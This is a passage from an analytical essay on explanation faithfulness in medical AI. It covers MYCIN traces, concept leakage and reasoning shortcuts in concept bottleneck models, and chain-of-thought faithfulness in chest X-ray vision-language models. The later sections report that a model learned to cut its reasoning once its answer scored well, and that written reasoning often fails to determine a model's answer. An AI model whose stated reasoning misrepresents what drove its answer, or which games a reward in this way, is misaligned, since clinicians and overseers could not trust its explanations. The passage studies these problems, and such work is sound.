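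Plausibility is easier to achieve, because a builder who names a node "carina" makes every trace that includes it more convincing without changing any calculation. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility as an aim of the person who explains, and conclude that pursuing it is an ethical issue.

### The missing reasons in MYCIN's traces

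MYCIN, the rule-based drug adviser, had no neural networks, so its traces lacked the gaps that networks leave. Clancey, who built GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, still found the traces disappointing. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes what the students could not learn from them.

When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule that depended on the answer and the conclusion that rule would support. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. By typing WHY repeatedly, the user reached a rule about corticosteroids. If a patient with bacterial meningitis takes these drugs and the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial, the rule suggests *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria. The chain of rules was accurate but left out the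 medical reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

Another MYCIN rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows this can also judge when to break the rule, such as when the infection may kill the child. MYCIN could only cite the rule, not the reason for it. The same objection applies to SimpleMind's files. They place the left kidney 5 to 10 cm left of the spine, but a transplanted kidney usually sits in the pelvis. A reader has to know what the range is for to see that it doesn't apply to such a patient.

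MYCIN's traces also did not show why it asked questions in a particular order. The software tried rules in numerical order, and their numbers depended on when people had entered them. If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, it was because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. A student who took this order for a doctor's plan would have learned to ask questions in an order set by data entry.

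Individual conditions could also mislead readers. The alcoholism rule applied only to patients over 17 because its writers assumed that children were not alcoholics. Age was not evidence about which bacteria were present, but in the trace it looked just like the medical evidence. Some terms had also drifted in meaning. "Significant" had come to cover both signs of infection and samples free of contamination. MYCIN could still perform well with this term, but a reader couldn't tell which meaning a rule relied on.

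Each of these traces correctly showed which steps led from an input to an output. But someone who asks "why?" may want to know why the rule is sound, why the program considered one possibility before another, or when to ignore the rule. A correct trace doesn't answer these questions, and it can mislead a person who believes it does.

Recording more detail is not enough to supply the missing reasons, because people need different amounts of explanation. Clancey observes that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. People stop asking when an explanation connects with something they already understand. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people see why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.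 So even a system that is readable by design may need explanations added afterwards.

### The case for post-hoc explanations

Like MYCIN, many of the physicians Clancey's team questioned couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reporting steps they had consciously taken. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues more generally that medicine relies on experts' explanations even though these often don't match the process that produced the experts' judgements, so the critics owe a reason for holding software to a higher standard. Lipton had already observed that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

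Hatherley and colleagues grant that post-hoc explanations such as heatmaps only approximate what a network does, but claim that they can still be useful. They can help doctors predict how a change in the input would alter the output. They can also improve decisions, as in one experiment where radiologists were more accurate with heatmaps than with a black box alone. Together with information about how developers built and tested a system, they can give a doctor reason to accept its advice.

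Science and teaching offer some support. Physicists learn much from idealised models that are literally false. Clancey mentions that medical students used to picture bacteria "eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that mechanism, but the picture still helps students remember the correct sign.

Creel adds that an accurate record may be the wrong thing to give a doctor, since a diagnostic network may weigh thousands of small factors and a doctor could not use a list of them. A method called LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case and produces something like "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. The network never makes such a list, but Creel still counts the result as a gain in functional transparency because it reveals which features mattered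 near that decision.

Critics also worry that explanations encourage over-reliance. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations do this too, and that hospitals can reduce the risk. For example, the software could withhold its advice until the doctor has made an independent judgement, or impose a thirty-second wait.

The best reply to this defence is an example in one of its own footnotes. A manager rejects a proposal and cites a genuine lack of money, but the real motive is fear of losing influence. The lack of money is a good reason to reject the proposal, but the manager would still reject it if money became available. Anyone who relied on the stated reason would be wrong about what could change the decision.

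Rudin recounts a case in which a medical network picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine. Suppose a post-hoc explanation had pointed to cloudy lungs instead. Wherever doctors used portable machines mostly for very ill patients, cloudy lungs and the word would tend to appear together, and the explanation would seem to work. At a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, the network's output could change while the lungs looked the same, and the explanation would not show the doctor why.

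The comparison with people is also less reassuring than it seems, because unfaithful human explanations have done harm. Lipton cites evidence that attributing admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A human colleague can also answer a further question and reconsider the patient, which a heatmap can't do.

Even so, Rudin's argument does not refute the defence's point that an explanation can help without being faithful. A doctor may reasonably prefer a helpful approximation to an accurate record that nobody can use. It remains uncertain how well the approximation holds up in unusual cases. Better performance can't settle that, since Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system improved its users' decisions by highlighting random words. If explanations are judged by usefulness, as the appeal to human standards implies,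 SimpleMind's blackboard also has no automatic advantage over a heatmap, and both need trials with doctors.

### Transparency as a relation to the reader

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, argue that transparency is an affordance, a designer's term for what a thing allows a particular person to do, rather than a property of the model. A list of candidate regions with confidence scores may be transparent to SimpleMind's developers and meaningless to an intensive care nurse. MYCIN had this weakness too because its explanations, according to Wallis and Shortliffe, took no account of the questioner's aims or characteristics.

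Chen and colleagues reviewed 68 papers from 2012 to 2021 on transparent systems for medical images. Only 30 specified who the users would be. None reported research into users' needs before the system was built, and only three evaluated the system with end users. The review suggests that most of these teams had little basis for saying that their systems were transparent to clinicians.

The review also grades the evidence that a design will suit its users. Level 0 is no evidence, and level 1 is a single round of research such as a survey. Level 2 is public evidence, including clinical guidelines, and level 3 comes from repeated feedback during development. A safe zone taken from the medical literature would probably reach level 2. That is a reason to expect doctors to recognise the rule, but it is little evidence that they would understand the trace.

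If transparency were only a relation to users, a convincing but false explanation could count as transparent. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Whether the recorded height of a tube determined the system's verdict is a fact about the software, regardless of who reads the record.

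Part of the dispute is about words. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that authors use "opacity" both for properties of AI systems and for the situation of the people who deal with them. Chen and colleagues are right that understanding requires a reader, but a record can be faithful without one, as Jacovi and Goldberg rightly point out. Anyone who claims that a system is transparent should therefore specify which steps the record describes faithfully and who has shown that they can understand it.

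Lipton suggests that where people have a right to contest an automated decision, an explanation should contain claims that someone could show to be false, and offer a way to change the decision if they are. Written rules and named landmarks suit this well, because a doctor can object that the marked point isn't the carina, and the rules can then produce a new verdict from the corrected point. A heatmap contains no comparable claim for the doctor to correct.

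## Tests of whether intermediate states mean what they say

A doctor who corrects the carina entry on SimpleMind's blackboard assumes that the entry represents the carina. Researchers have tested assumptions like this mostly on a simpler, related system, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts from an image and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020. Later experiments have found several ways a concept's predicted value can represent something other than the concept it is named for.

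### The concept bottleneck model

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual notation to describe models built for experiments with people. An encoder *g* turns an image *x* into a list of concept values between 0 and 1, and a predictor *f* turns the list into a label, so *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Here *g* stands for the network, and *f* takes the place of SimpleMind's written rules. One of the models tells two species of sparrow apart from six concepts, including "striped chest" and "white throat". If the encoder misses the stripes, a user can change the value for "striped chest" from 0 to 1. This intervention replaces *g*(*x*) with a corrected list *c̃*, and the model computes a new label, *f*(*c̃*).

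The predictor's only input is the concept values, so two images with the same values always get the same label. No experiment is therefore needed to show that the recorded values produced the decision.

Correct labels don't establish what the intermediate values mean. Suppose we swap the positions of "striped chest" and "white throat" in the encoder's output of a working sparrow model, and make the predictor read them in the swapped order. If *π* is the swap, the new model computes *f*(*π*⁻¹(*π*(*g*(*x*)))), which equals *f*(*g*(*x*)). Every image gets the same label as before, so measuring label accuracy can't reveal that two of the six names are now wrong.

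The same labels can also fit quite different sets of concepts. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) constructed six clusters of points that a model could classify with three yes-or-no concepts. Seven combinations of concepts classified the points accurately, and the labels gave no basis for choosing among them.

The names therefore have to come from somewhere else, normally from people who label the concepts in the training images. Developers can use those labels in three ways:

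- In *independent* training, the encoder learns to match the concept labels, and the predictor learns separately from the true concept values.
- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs.
- In *joint* training, both learn together by minimising *λ* × (concept error) + (label error). At *λ* = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the model is an ordinary neural network.

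### Concept leakage

Suppose that two equally common species of sparrow, A and B, always have striped chests. Knowing that a bird is striped then doesn't help tell A from B. But suppose the encoder gives "striped" a value of 0.6 for every A and 0.7 for every B.

| Value of "striped" | Species A | Species B | Accuracy of the species label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 50% at best |
| Predicted | 0.6 | 0.7 | 100%, with a cut-off at 0.65 |
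| Predicted, then rounded | 1 | 1 | 50% at best |
| Corrected by a user | 1 | 1 | 50%, since the cut-off makes every bird a B |

The two predicted values for stripes, 0.6 and 0.7, both round to "yes", so a check of concept accuracy finds no mistake. But the predictor uses the difference between them to identify the species. A birdwatcher would interpret the values as degrees of confidence about stripes, when they actually encode the species. Correcting both to 1, the true value, makes half of the labels wrong.

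This is concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the soft values *ĉ* give about the label *y* beyond the yes-or-no values *c*, or *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*), where *H* is the remaining uncertainty. In the sparrow example, the yes-or-no value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft value leaves none, so the leakage is one bit, which is all the information needed to identify the species.

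Leakage occurs in trained models too. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all images of fours and fives, so both concepts were always false. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a predictor using the true concept values could be at most 50 percent accurate, but the model reached 69 percent.

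The researchers trained the encoder before the predictor and without the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not favor outputs that would help with this task. The encoder's output still depended on how far each image lay from the boundary it had learned between "four" and "not four". A nine may lie closer to that boundary than a zero does. The predictor learned to use these distances, which reflected the general shape of the digits.

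Joint training directly rewards the encoder for leaking extra information about the label through the concept values. In a second experiment, three independent yes-or-no concepts decided the label by majority vote, but the model had only two of them. Its performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the true values of two concepts, the highest possible AUC is 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third. Adding a spare, unnamed value for the missing concept did not reliably keep that information out of the named ones.

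The evidence from medical images is similar. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten clinical concepts to predict a grade of osteoarthritis. They jointly trained each model to estimate one concept from the X-ray and predict the grade from that estimate. These models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while predictors given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The lower errors imply that the estimates carried information beyond the concept itself.

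Margeloiu and colleagues found that models trained in the other two ways were much closer to the true-value predictor, and suggested that only independent training may achieve what the designers intended. Some leakage may also occur in sequential training, since in their results the sequential models had a lower error than the true-value predictor for nine of the ten concepts. The differences were at most 0.09, but they are consistent with the result with the digits.

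They also made heatmaps of the image regions behind individual concepts in bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. This happened with independent training too, so the label's influence on the encoder can't be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that separately trained encoders drew on the entire bird. Occasionally a map for bill shape highlighted the bill, but the same regions also drove other concepts, so a user who saw only that map would be misled.

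The bird data may make the problem look worse than it is. In the version these experiments used, every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so an encoder can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the colour of its legs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that tests need concept labels for each image before anyone concludes that these models can't use the right features. Heatmaps can also misrepresent what a model relies on, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing heatmap methods don't suit concept models well.

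### Measuring leakage and removing it

Two models can be equally accurate on both concepts and labels but differ greatly in leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained such a pair on synthetic data in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Both were more than 99 percent accurate on the concepts and about 99 percent accurate on the labels. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, one model performed as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short.

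To detect such differences, they compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept does. For one concept, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

CTL = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*, *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)/*H*(*y*)),

where *I* is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another. For the sparrows, the score is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost after intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The weakest was for photographs of skin lesions, so a low score offers less reassurance there.

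Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes: too little weight on the concept labels, concept values that can hold more detail than the labels do, a predictor too simple for the task, and a missing concept. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts. During training, the model may encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A pathologist who then corrected the grade would unknowingly erase them. They conclude that developers should not use a concept model for a given task and dataset if no predictor does well on the true concepts.

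A low leakage score can also be misleading, because a model can get one without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs and reported leakage scores (CTL) of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.1084 for the leakiest design and 0.0017 for an energy-based one. The energy-based design had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score is therefore useful only alongside a check that the label depends on the concepts.

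The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the predictor sees it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, as it should have, on tasks where the concepts were deliberately uninformative. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised information bottleneck, a limit on how much information the concept values can carry. However, rounding also removes the difference between a confident "yes" and a doubtful one, so the predictor can no longer use it. Rounding is also only a partial remedy, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a good deal about the images.

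Other designs add unnamed values to supply what the concepts leave out. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied what happens when a user of such a model corrects concepts one by one. They used bird photographs with 50 concepts. One existing training method rewards the model for doing well once all the concepts are correct. With this method, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the model's average error. But in 91.2 percent of the sampled orders of correction, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

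One reason is that a partly corrected list may be a combination that never appeared in the predictor's training data. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each correction that made the prediction worse. The share of correction orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 percent, and the average size of the worst harm fell by 92.6 percent, with label accuracy still at about 78 percent. The remaining harm is small on average, but averages over many images don't show how often a true correction would mislead a user about one bird. A doctor would also correct two or three entries at most, not the full list.

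### Reasoning shortcuts

Wrong meanings can also go unnoticed in systems that use written rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which networks supply the concepts and symbolic rules derive the label. Its main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If the car learns only from the correct actions, its network can swap the two concepts without changing when the car stops.

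| What is on the road | What the network reports | Correct action | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |

The car follows the rule and acts correctly every time, so training does not correct the network. But the car's explanation, "I stopped for a red light", is false whenever it stopped for a pedestrian. Suppose a second rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency with a pedestrian on the road and no red light, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on.

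*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Unlike leakage, a shortcut doesn't depend on soft values, so rounding the swapped concepts might change nothing.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can always satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. A system trained mainly to satisfy "if there is a breathing tube, its tip is in the windpipe" could do so by never reporting a tube.

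Developers can sometimes prove that the rules allow no shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, do this by counting the solutions that the rules allow. In one example, four outputs, *n*₀ to *n*₃, should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are that *n*₀ + *n*₃ = 3 and *n*₁ + *n*₂ = 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, and seven of them are shortcuts. Specifying that *n*₁ is 1 forces *n*₂ to be 2 and leaves two assignments. (The paper gives four, but only the digits 0 and 3 remain to be placed.) Specifying that *n*₀ is 0 then leaves only the intended assignment.

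The rules exclude shortcuts only if exactly one assignment satisfies them. No swap of two concepts may turn one valid assignment into another, but ruling out swaps isn't enough, because three or more concepts can change places in a cycle. Takemura and colleagues provide a program that searches for every alternative assignment and another that adds rules until no alternatives remain. The search can become impractical for large rule sets, since the general problem is coNP-complete and no fast method is known for such problems. A few well-chosen concept labels often remove the ambiguity with less work, although in the worst case people must label every ambiguous output.

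A clean result from this program is limited because the analysis assumes that each output consistently stands for one concept, whereas an output in a real network may respond to a mixture. The analysis also identifies only which shortcuts the rules permit, not whether a particular network has learned one. According to Marconato and colleagues, that also depends on which situations the training data cover, what the network can learn and how training scores its errors. They write that shortcuts are hard both to detect and to prevent without concept labels.

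### Modules that did not match their names

The components of a modular system can have misleading names too. A neural module network answers a question by chaining small networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check whether a photograph shows two dogs on grass, it might find the dogs, keep those on grass, count them and compare the result with two. Training on answers alone doesn't force each module to do the job it is named for, so this sequence may not explain the answer. If "find" marked half the objects in the picture, a flexible "count" module could learn to recognise the dogs itself.

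*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) compared each module's output with what the module's name implied, using one task about pairs of photographs and one about written passages. The two often differed, even though the networks answered well. Faithfulness improved greatly, with little loss of accuracy, when the researchers also trained the modules on their intermediate outputs and chose more suitable designs for them. As with reasoning shortcuts, the fix required people to supply the meaning of the intermediate steps.

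### Correct diagnoses with wrong concepts

A model can use a concept with the right meaning and still misjudge it for a particular patient. In the knee X-ray experiment, when the predictor was given the true values of all ten concepts, its error on the grade was 0.16. The independently trained model used the same predictor with its own estimates of the concepts, and its error was 0.44, so the whole difference came from errors in those estimates.

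Such mistakes can also occur when the diagnosis is correct, so checking only the diagnosis would miss them. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that consult concepts one at a time until they can make a diagnosis. In one example, four methods correctly diagnosed a melanoma from a photograph, but three of them relied on at least one concept that the software had got wrong. Across five medical datasets, 27.1 percent of the correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method involved at least one wrong concept.

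Their own method, ReCAP, reduced the figure to 9.6 percent. It lets the concept network abstain when its answer is too uncertain. At each step, it picks the concept that should best separate patients with different diagnoses. Afterwards, it removes any concept whose absence would leave the diagnosis the same and its probability almost unchanged. The final explanations contained two concepts on average, compared with 4.7 for the strongest earlier method.

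Much of the gain comes from this brevity. If each concept is wrong 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, an explanation with two concepts is entirely correct about 90 percent of the time, and one with five concepts about 77 percent. In a simulation without abstention, ReCAP's individual concepts were wrong slightly more often than a rival method's, but its explanations were more often free of errors because they were shorter. On real blood-cell images, ReCAP also did better when the explanations were the same length, so the choice of concepts matters too.

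The order in which ReCAP selects concepts doesn't follow clinical importance, so a doctor shouldn't read it as a ranking of the evidence. For each possible answer about a concept, ReCAP cubes the answer's probability and multiplies it by *G*, the uncertainty about the diagnosis that would remain. *G* is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses. ReCAP adds up the results and selects the concept with the lowest total. Take two equally likely diseases and a rare sign that occurs in 10 percent of patients and proves the first disease. Its total is 0.1³ × 0 + 0.9³ × 0.494, or about 0.36. A sign that occurs in half the patients and is unrelated to the disease scores 2 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.125, so ReCAP would select the useless sign first. Selecting a sign that is uninformative on its own helps when it is informative in combination with another, and the final pruning can remove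 a sign that proves irrelevant.

ReCAP has a mathematical guarantee about how well the *reported* concepts separate the diagnoses. For a fixed number of questions, its step-by-step choices achieve on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the separation that the best possible strategy would. That strategy uses the same imperfect reports, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many of them are false. The guarantee also assumes exact probabilities, weakens when the software has to estimate them, and applies before pruning. The reduction to 9.6 percent is therefore an experimental result, and it still leaves almost one correct diagnosis in ten with a false finding in its explanation.

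### Rules extracted after training

All these systems have named concepts from the start, but another approach derives rules from an ordinary trained network. *From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that read medical X-rays. Its software rounds the response of each kernel, a small pattern detector inside the network, to "on" or "off". It then builds rules such as "if kernels 3 and 8 are on, the image shows disease". Clinicians help name the kernels by looking at the image regions that activate them.

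Here the network makes the decision and the rules only imitate it, which is the reverse of SimpleMind. Developers judge the rules by fidelity, the share of cases in which they agree with the network, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies. The kernels' names are also less reliable, because nobody trained kernel 8 to detect what a clinician later thinks it detects. Rounding can also hide leakage. If the network relies on the difference between responses of 0.6 and 0.7, the extracted rule omits that difference because it shows "on" for both.

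The method does allow a test beyond reading the rules. Ngan and colleagues removed kernels that had no clinically meaningful interpretation and report that the model performed as well without them. This is evidence that the network didn't need those kernels, at least on average, but it doesn't confirm that the remaining kernels were named correctly. Extraction is most useful when a hospital already has an accurate network and wants to find out whether it relies on something suspicious.

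### Components trained separately on labelled anatomy

SimpleMind's tube checker is closest to an independently trained concept model. Its networks learn to match anatomy that people have marked on X-rays, and people write the rules. The networks are not trained on the final verdict, which removes the cause of reasoning shortcuts. A network that confused the carina with the tip of the tube would get its training examples wrong, even if the final verdicts were right.

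Leakage is also unlikely to affect the verdict, and separate training is only part of the reason. The digits experiment showed that a separately trained encoder can still carry extra information, but a predictor has to learn to use that information, and a handwritten rule doesn't learn. If a relevant fact is missing from the knowledge base, the software will make mistakes instead of getting the fact from a value labelled as something else. This protection would weaken if developers let SimpleMind's optimiser adjust the rule to improve the final accuracy, because the rule would then be partly a trained predictor.

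A separately trained network can still find the right point by using the wrong part of the image. The independently trained bird models used the whole bird to classify its wings, and the carina network might rely on the collarbones, as in the earlier example. Marks on individual X-rays should discourage this more than labels shared by a whole species, since the carina's position varies between patients. A test on patients with unusual anatomy would show whether the network relies on the collarbones.

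Even without leakage, ordinary detection errors can make an accurate correction harmful. Suppose the tip of a tube is 6 cm above the carina, and the software marks both points 2 cm too high. The errors cancel, so the recorded height is 6 cm and the verdict is right. A doctor who notices the misplaced carina and moves only that point to its true position gets a height of 8 cm and a false alert.

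## Written reasoning as the working memory of vision-language models

When a doctor changes the carina's position in SimpleMind, a written rule recalculates the verdict. A vision-language model has no such rule, but it can write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, serves as its working memory. The model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. If the model writes "the tip lies 6 cm above the carina", that sentence becomes part of the input for the verdict.

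A concept bottleneck model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), so its decision depends on the image *x* only through the concepts *g*(*x*). If *g*(*x*) is instead the reasoning that a vision-language model writes about the image, the answer is *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), because the image remains part of the input. The answer could come entirely from the text, entirely from the image or from both. If it came entirely from the image, the model would give the same answer whatever it had written. A reader can't tell which case applies, because all three can produce the same words and answer.

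*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models often answer medical image questions less accurately with a chain of thought than without one. Writing out the reasoning must therefore change some answers, but this doesn't show that the answers follow from the reasons given.

### A chest X-ray model trained to think aloud

NVIDIA's chest X-ray model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, is a useful case because its developers published how they trained it. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that the model's reasoning traces "reveal why a conclusion was reached".

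The researchers first recorded radiologists thinking aloud over 100 chest X-rays, for 7 to 12 minutes each. This was too little material for training, so the researchers gave the transcripts as examples to a language model, which rewrote about 100,000 hospital reports in the same style. In the first training stage, the NVIDIA model learned to produce the rewritten text from the matching X-ray.

The language model rewrote each report without seeing the X-ray, writing reasoning that led to conclusions the radiologist had already reached. One report that the developers print briefly describes a chest tube, a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), some fluid and an enlarged heart. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe is open and that the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs appear normal. Nothing in the report supports these additions, though they may be true,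 since radiologists often leave out normal findings. The developers acknowledge that the extra detail can introduce noise, such as mild speculation, but assume that the volume and variety of the examples make up for it.

Other training data are made in a similar way. For *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave a model the correct answer and had it draft the reasoning. A second model then removed claims that the source article didn't support. The resulting reasoning is better grounded than a free rewrite, but it still teaches a model how to justify a supplied answer.

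NVIDIA's second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 responses to each X-ray, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

*r* = *r*_cor × *r*_fmt + *r*_len,

with three components:

- *r*_cor is the number of findings that appear on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear on either.
- *r*_fmt is 1 if the markers around the reasoning and the answer each appear exactly once, and 0 otherwise.
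- *r*_len is 0 for a response of at least 400 tokens and (*L* − 400)/400 for a shorter one of *L* tokens.

For example, if the correct list is "enlarged heart, pleural effusion" and the model adds "pneumothorax", two of the three findings match, so a correctly formatted 500-token response receives a reward of 0.67. A 300-token response with the same list loses 0.25 and receives 0.42. The reasoning directly affects the reward only through its markers and length. If the developers replaced it with equally long reasoning about another patient, the reward would be the same.

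This reward can still encourage useful reasoning indirectly. If carefully describing the lungs helps the model list the right findings, responses that include such a description will tend to receive higher rewards. But a correct list receives the same reward if it follows irrelevant text. The developers added the length penalty because the model had quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct, leaving out normal observations about the airways and bones. This suggests that the model didn't need much of the text to get the list right. The penalty restored the length, but any text of 400 tokens would avoid the penalty.

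The accuracy results are also weak evidence about the reasoning, because the developers scored only the final list. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms. After the second stage, the model averaged 60.0 out of 100 across all findings, and a version that started from only 25,000 rewritten reports reached 59.7. The other three-quarters of the example reasoning had therefore made almost no difference to accuracy.

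In one failure, the model reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there. When asked for its evidence, it cited a chest drain. Doctors use drains to treat this condition, so the two probably often appeared together in the training images. Myronenko and colleagues count this as an advantage of transparency, since a radiologist can recognise a bad reason and dismiss the conclusion. That is a benefit, but the model gave its reason only when questioned afterwards. Erasing the drain from the X-ray would have tested whether it caused the mistake. The two radiologists in NVIDIA's small reader study rated the reasoning highly, but their ratings measure only how plausible it was.

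The reward in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) takes reasoning into account by favouring responses whose evidence supports their claims, even over others that reach the same correct answer. Citing many observations for each claim raised the chance that one would fit, so the developers had to discourage the model from doing this. Even a well-supported claim can play no part in producing the answer.

### Changing the text and keeping the image

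Suppose researchers edit an X-ray so that an enlarged heart looks normal, and the model's reasoning and answer both change to "normal". This doesn't show whether the reasoning changed the answer or the image changed each separately, because editing the image affects both routes to the answer. If the researchers instead keep the original image and change only the word "enlarged" in the reasoning, any effect on the answer must come through the text. This tests mediation, meaning whether the image affects the answer through the text.

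Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each answered 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD, a collection of clinicians' questions about radiology images. The main results concern about 500 questions per model, nearly all of them answerable with yes or no. Another language model changed exactly one clinical detail in the reasoning and stated which answer the edited version implied. The experiment had two arms:

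- In the *re-prompting* arm, the edited text appeared in the prompt as "Evidence", with an instruction to rely on it alone.
- In the *prefix-forcing* arm, the edited text replaced the reasoning that the model had just written, and the model added only the answer.

The researchers counted how often the answer changed to the implied one. They also tried reworded reasoning that kept every clinical fact the same.

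| Text supplied | Outcome counted | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, as evidence | Implied answer | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited, as the model's own reasoning | Implied answer | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Reworded, as the model's own reasoning | Any changed answer | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Rewording had little effect, so the clinical content must have caused most of the changes. In the prefix-forcing arm, both models usually followed the text, but LLaVA-Med kept its original answer in 23.8 percent of cases and MedGemma in 38.4 percent, even though the text now contradicted it. A doctor reading a single chain of thought cannot tell whether it is one of these cases.

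The position of the text mattered more than any claim about who wrote it. When the prompt described the edited text as LLaVA-Med's "own earlier finding", the model adopted the implied answer in only 16.0 percent of cases. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that re-prompting gives a lower limit for how much a model uses its reasoning. This holds for the overall scores, but not for every kind of edit. MedGemma followed changes to location, diagnosis and severity less often with prefix-forcing than with re-prompting, although each of these results comes from fewer than 40 questions.

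With re-prompting, both models followed edits that swapped left and right less often than any other kind of edit, LLaVA-Med in 3.4 percent of cases and MedGemma in 26.3 percent. With prefix-forcing, these figures rose to 17.2 and 47.4 percent, compared with 86.0 and 74.3 percent for edits to whether a finding was present. LLaVA-Med still followed left-right edits least often, but MedGemma now followed edits to density and location slightly less often. The samples were again small, with 29 questions about sides for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. The difference is still worrying, because confusing left and right can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

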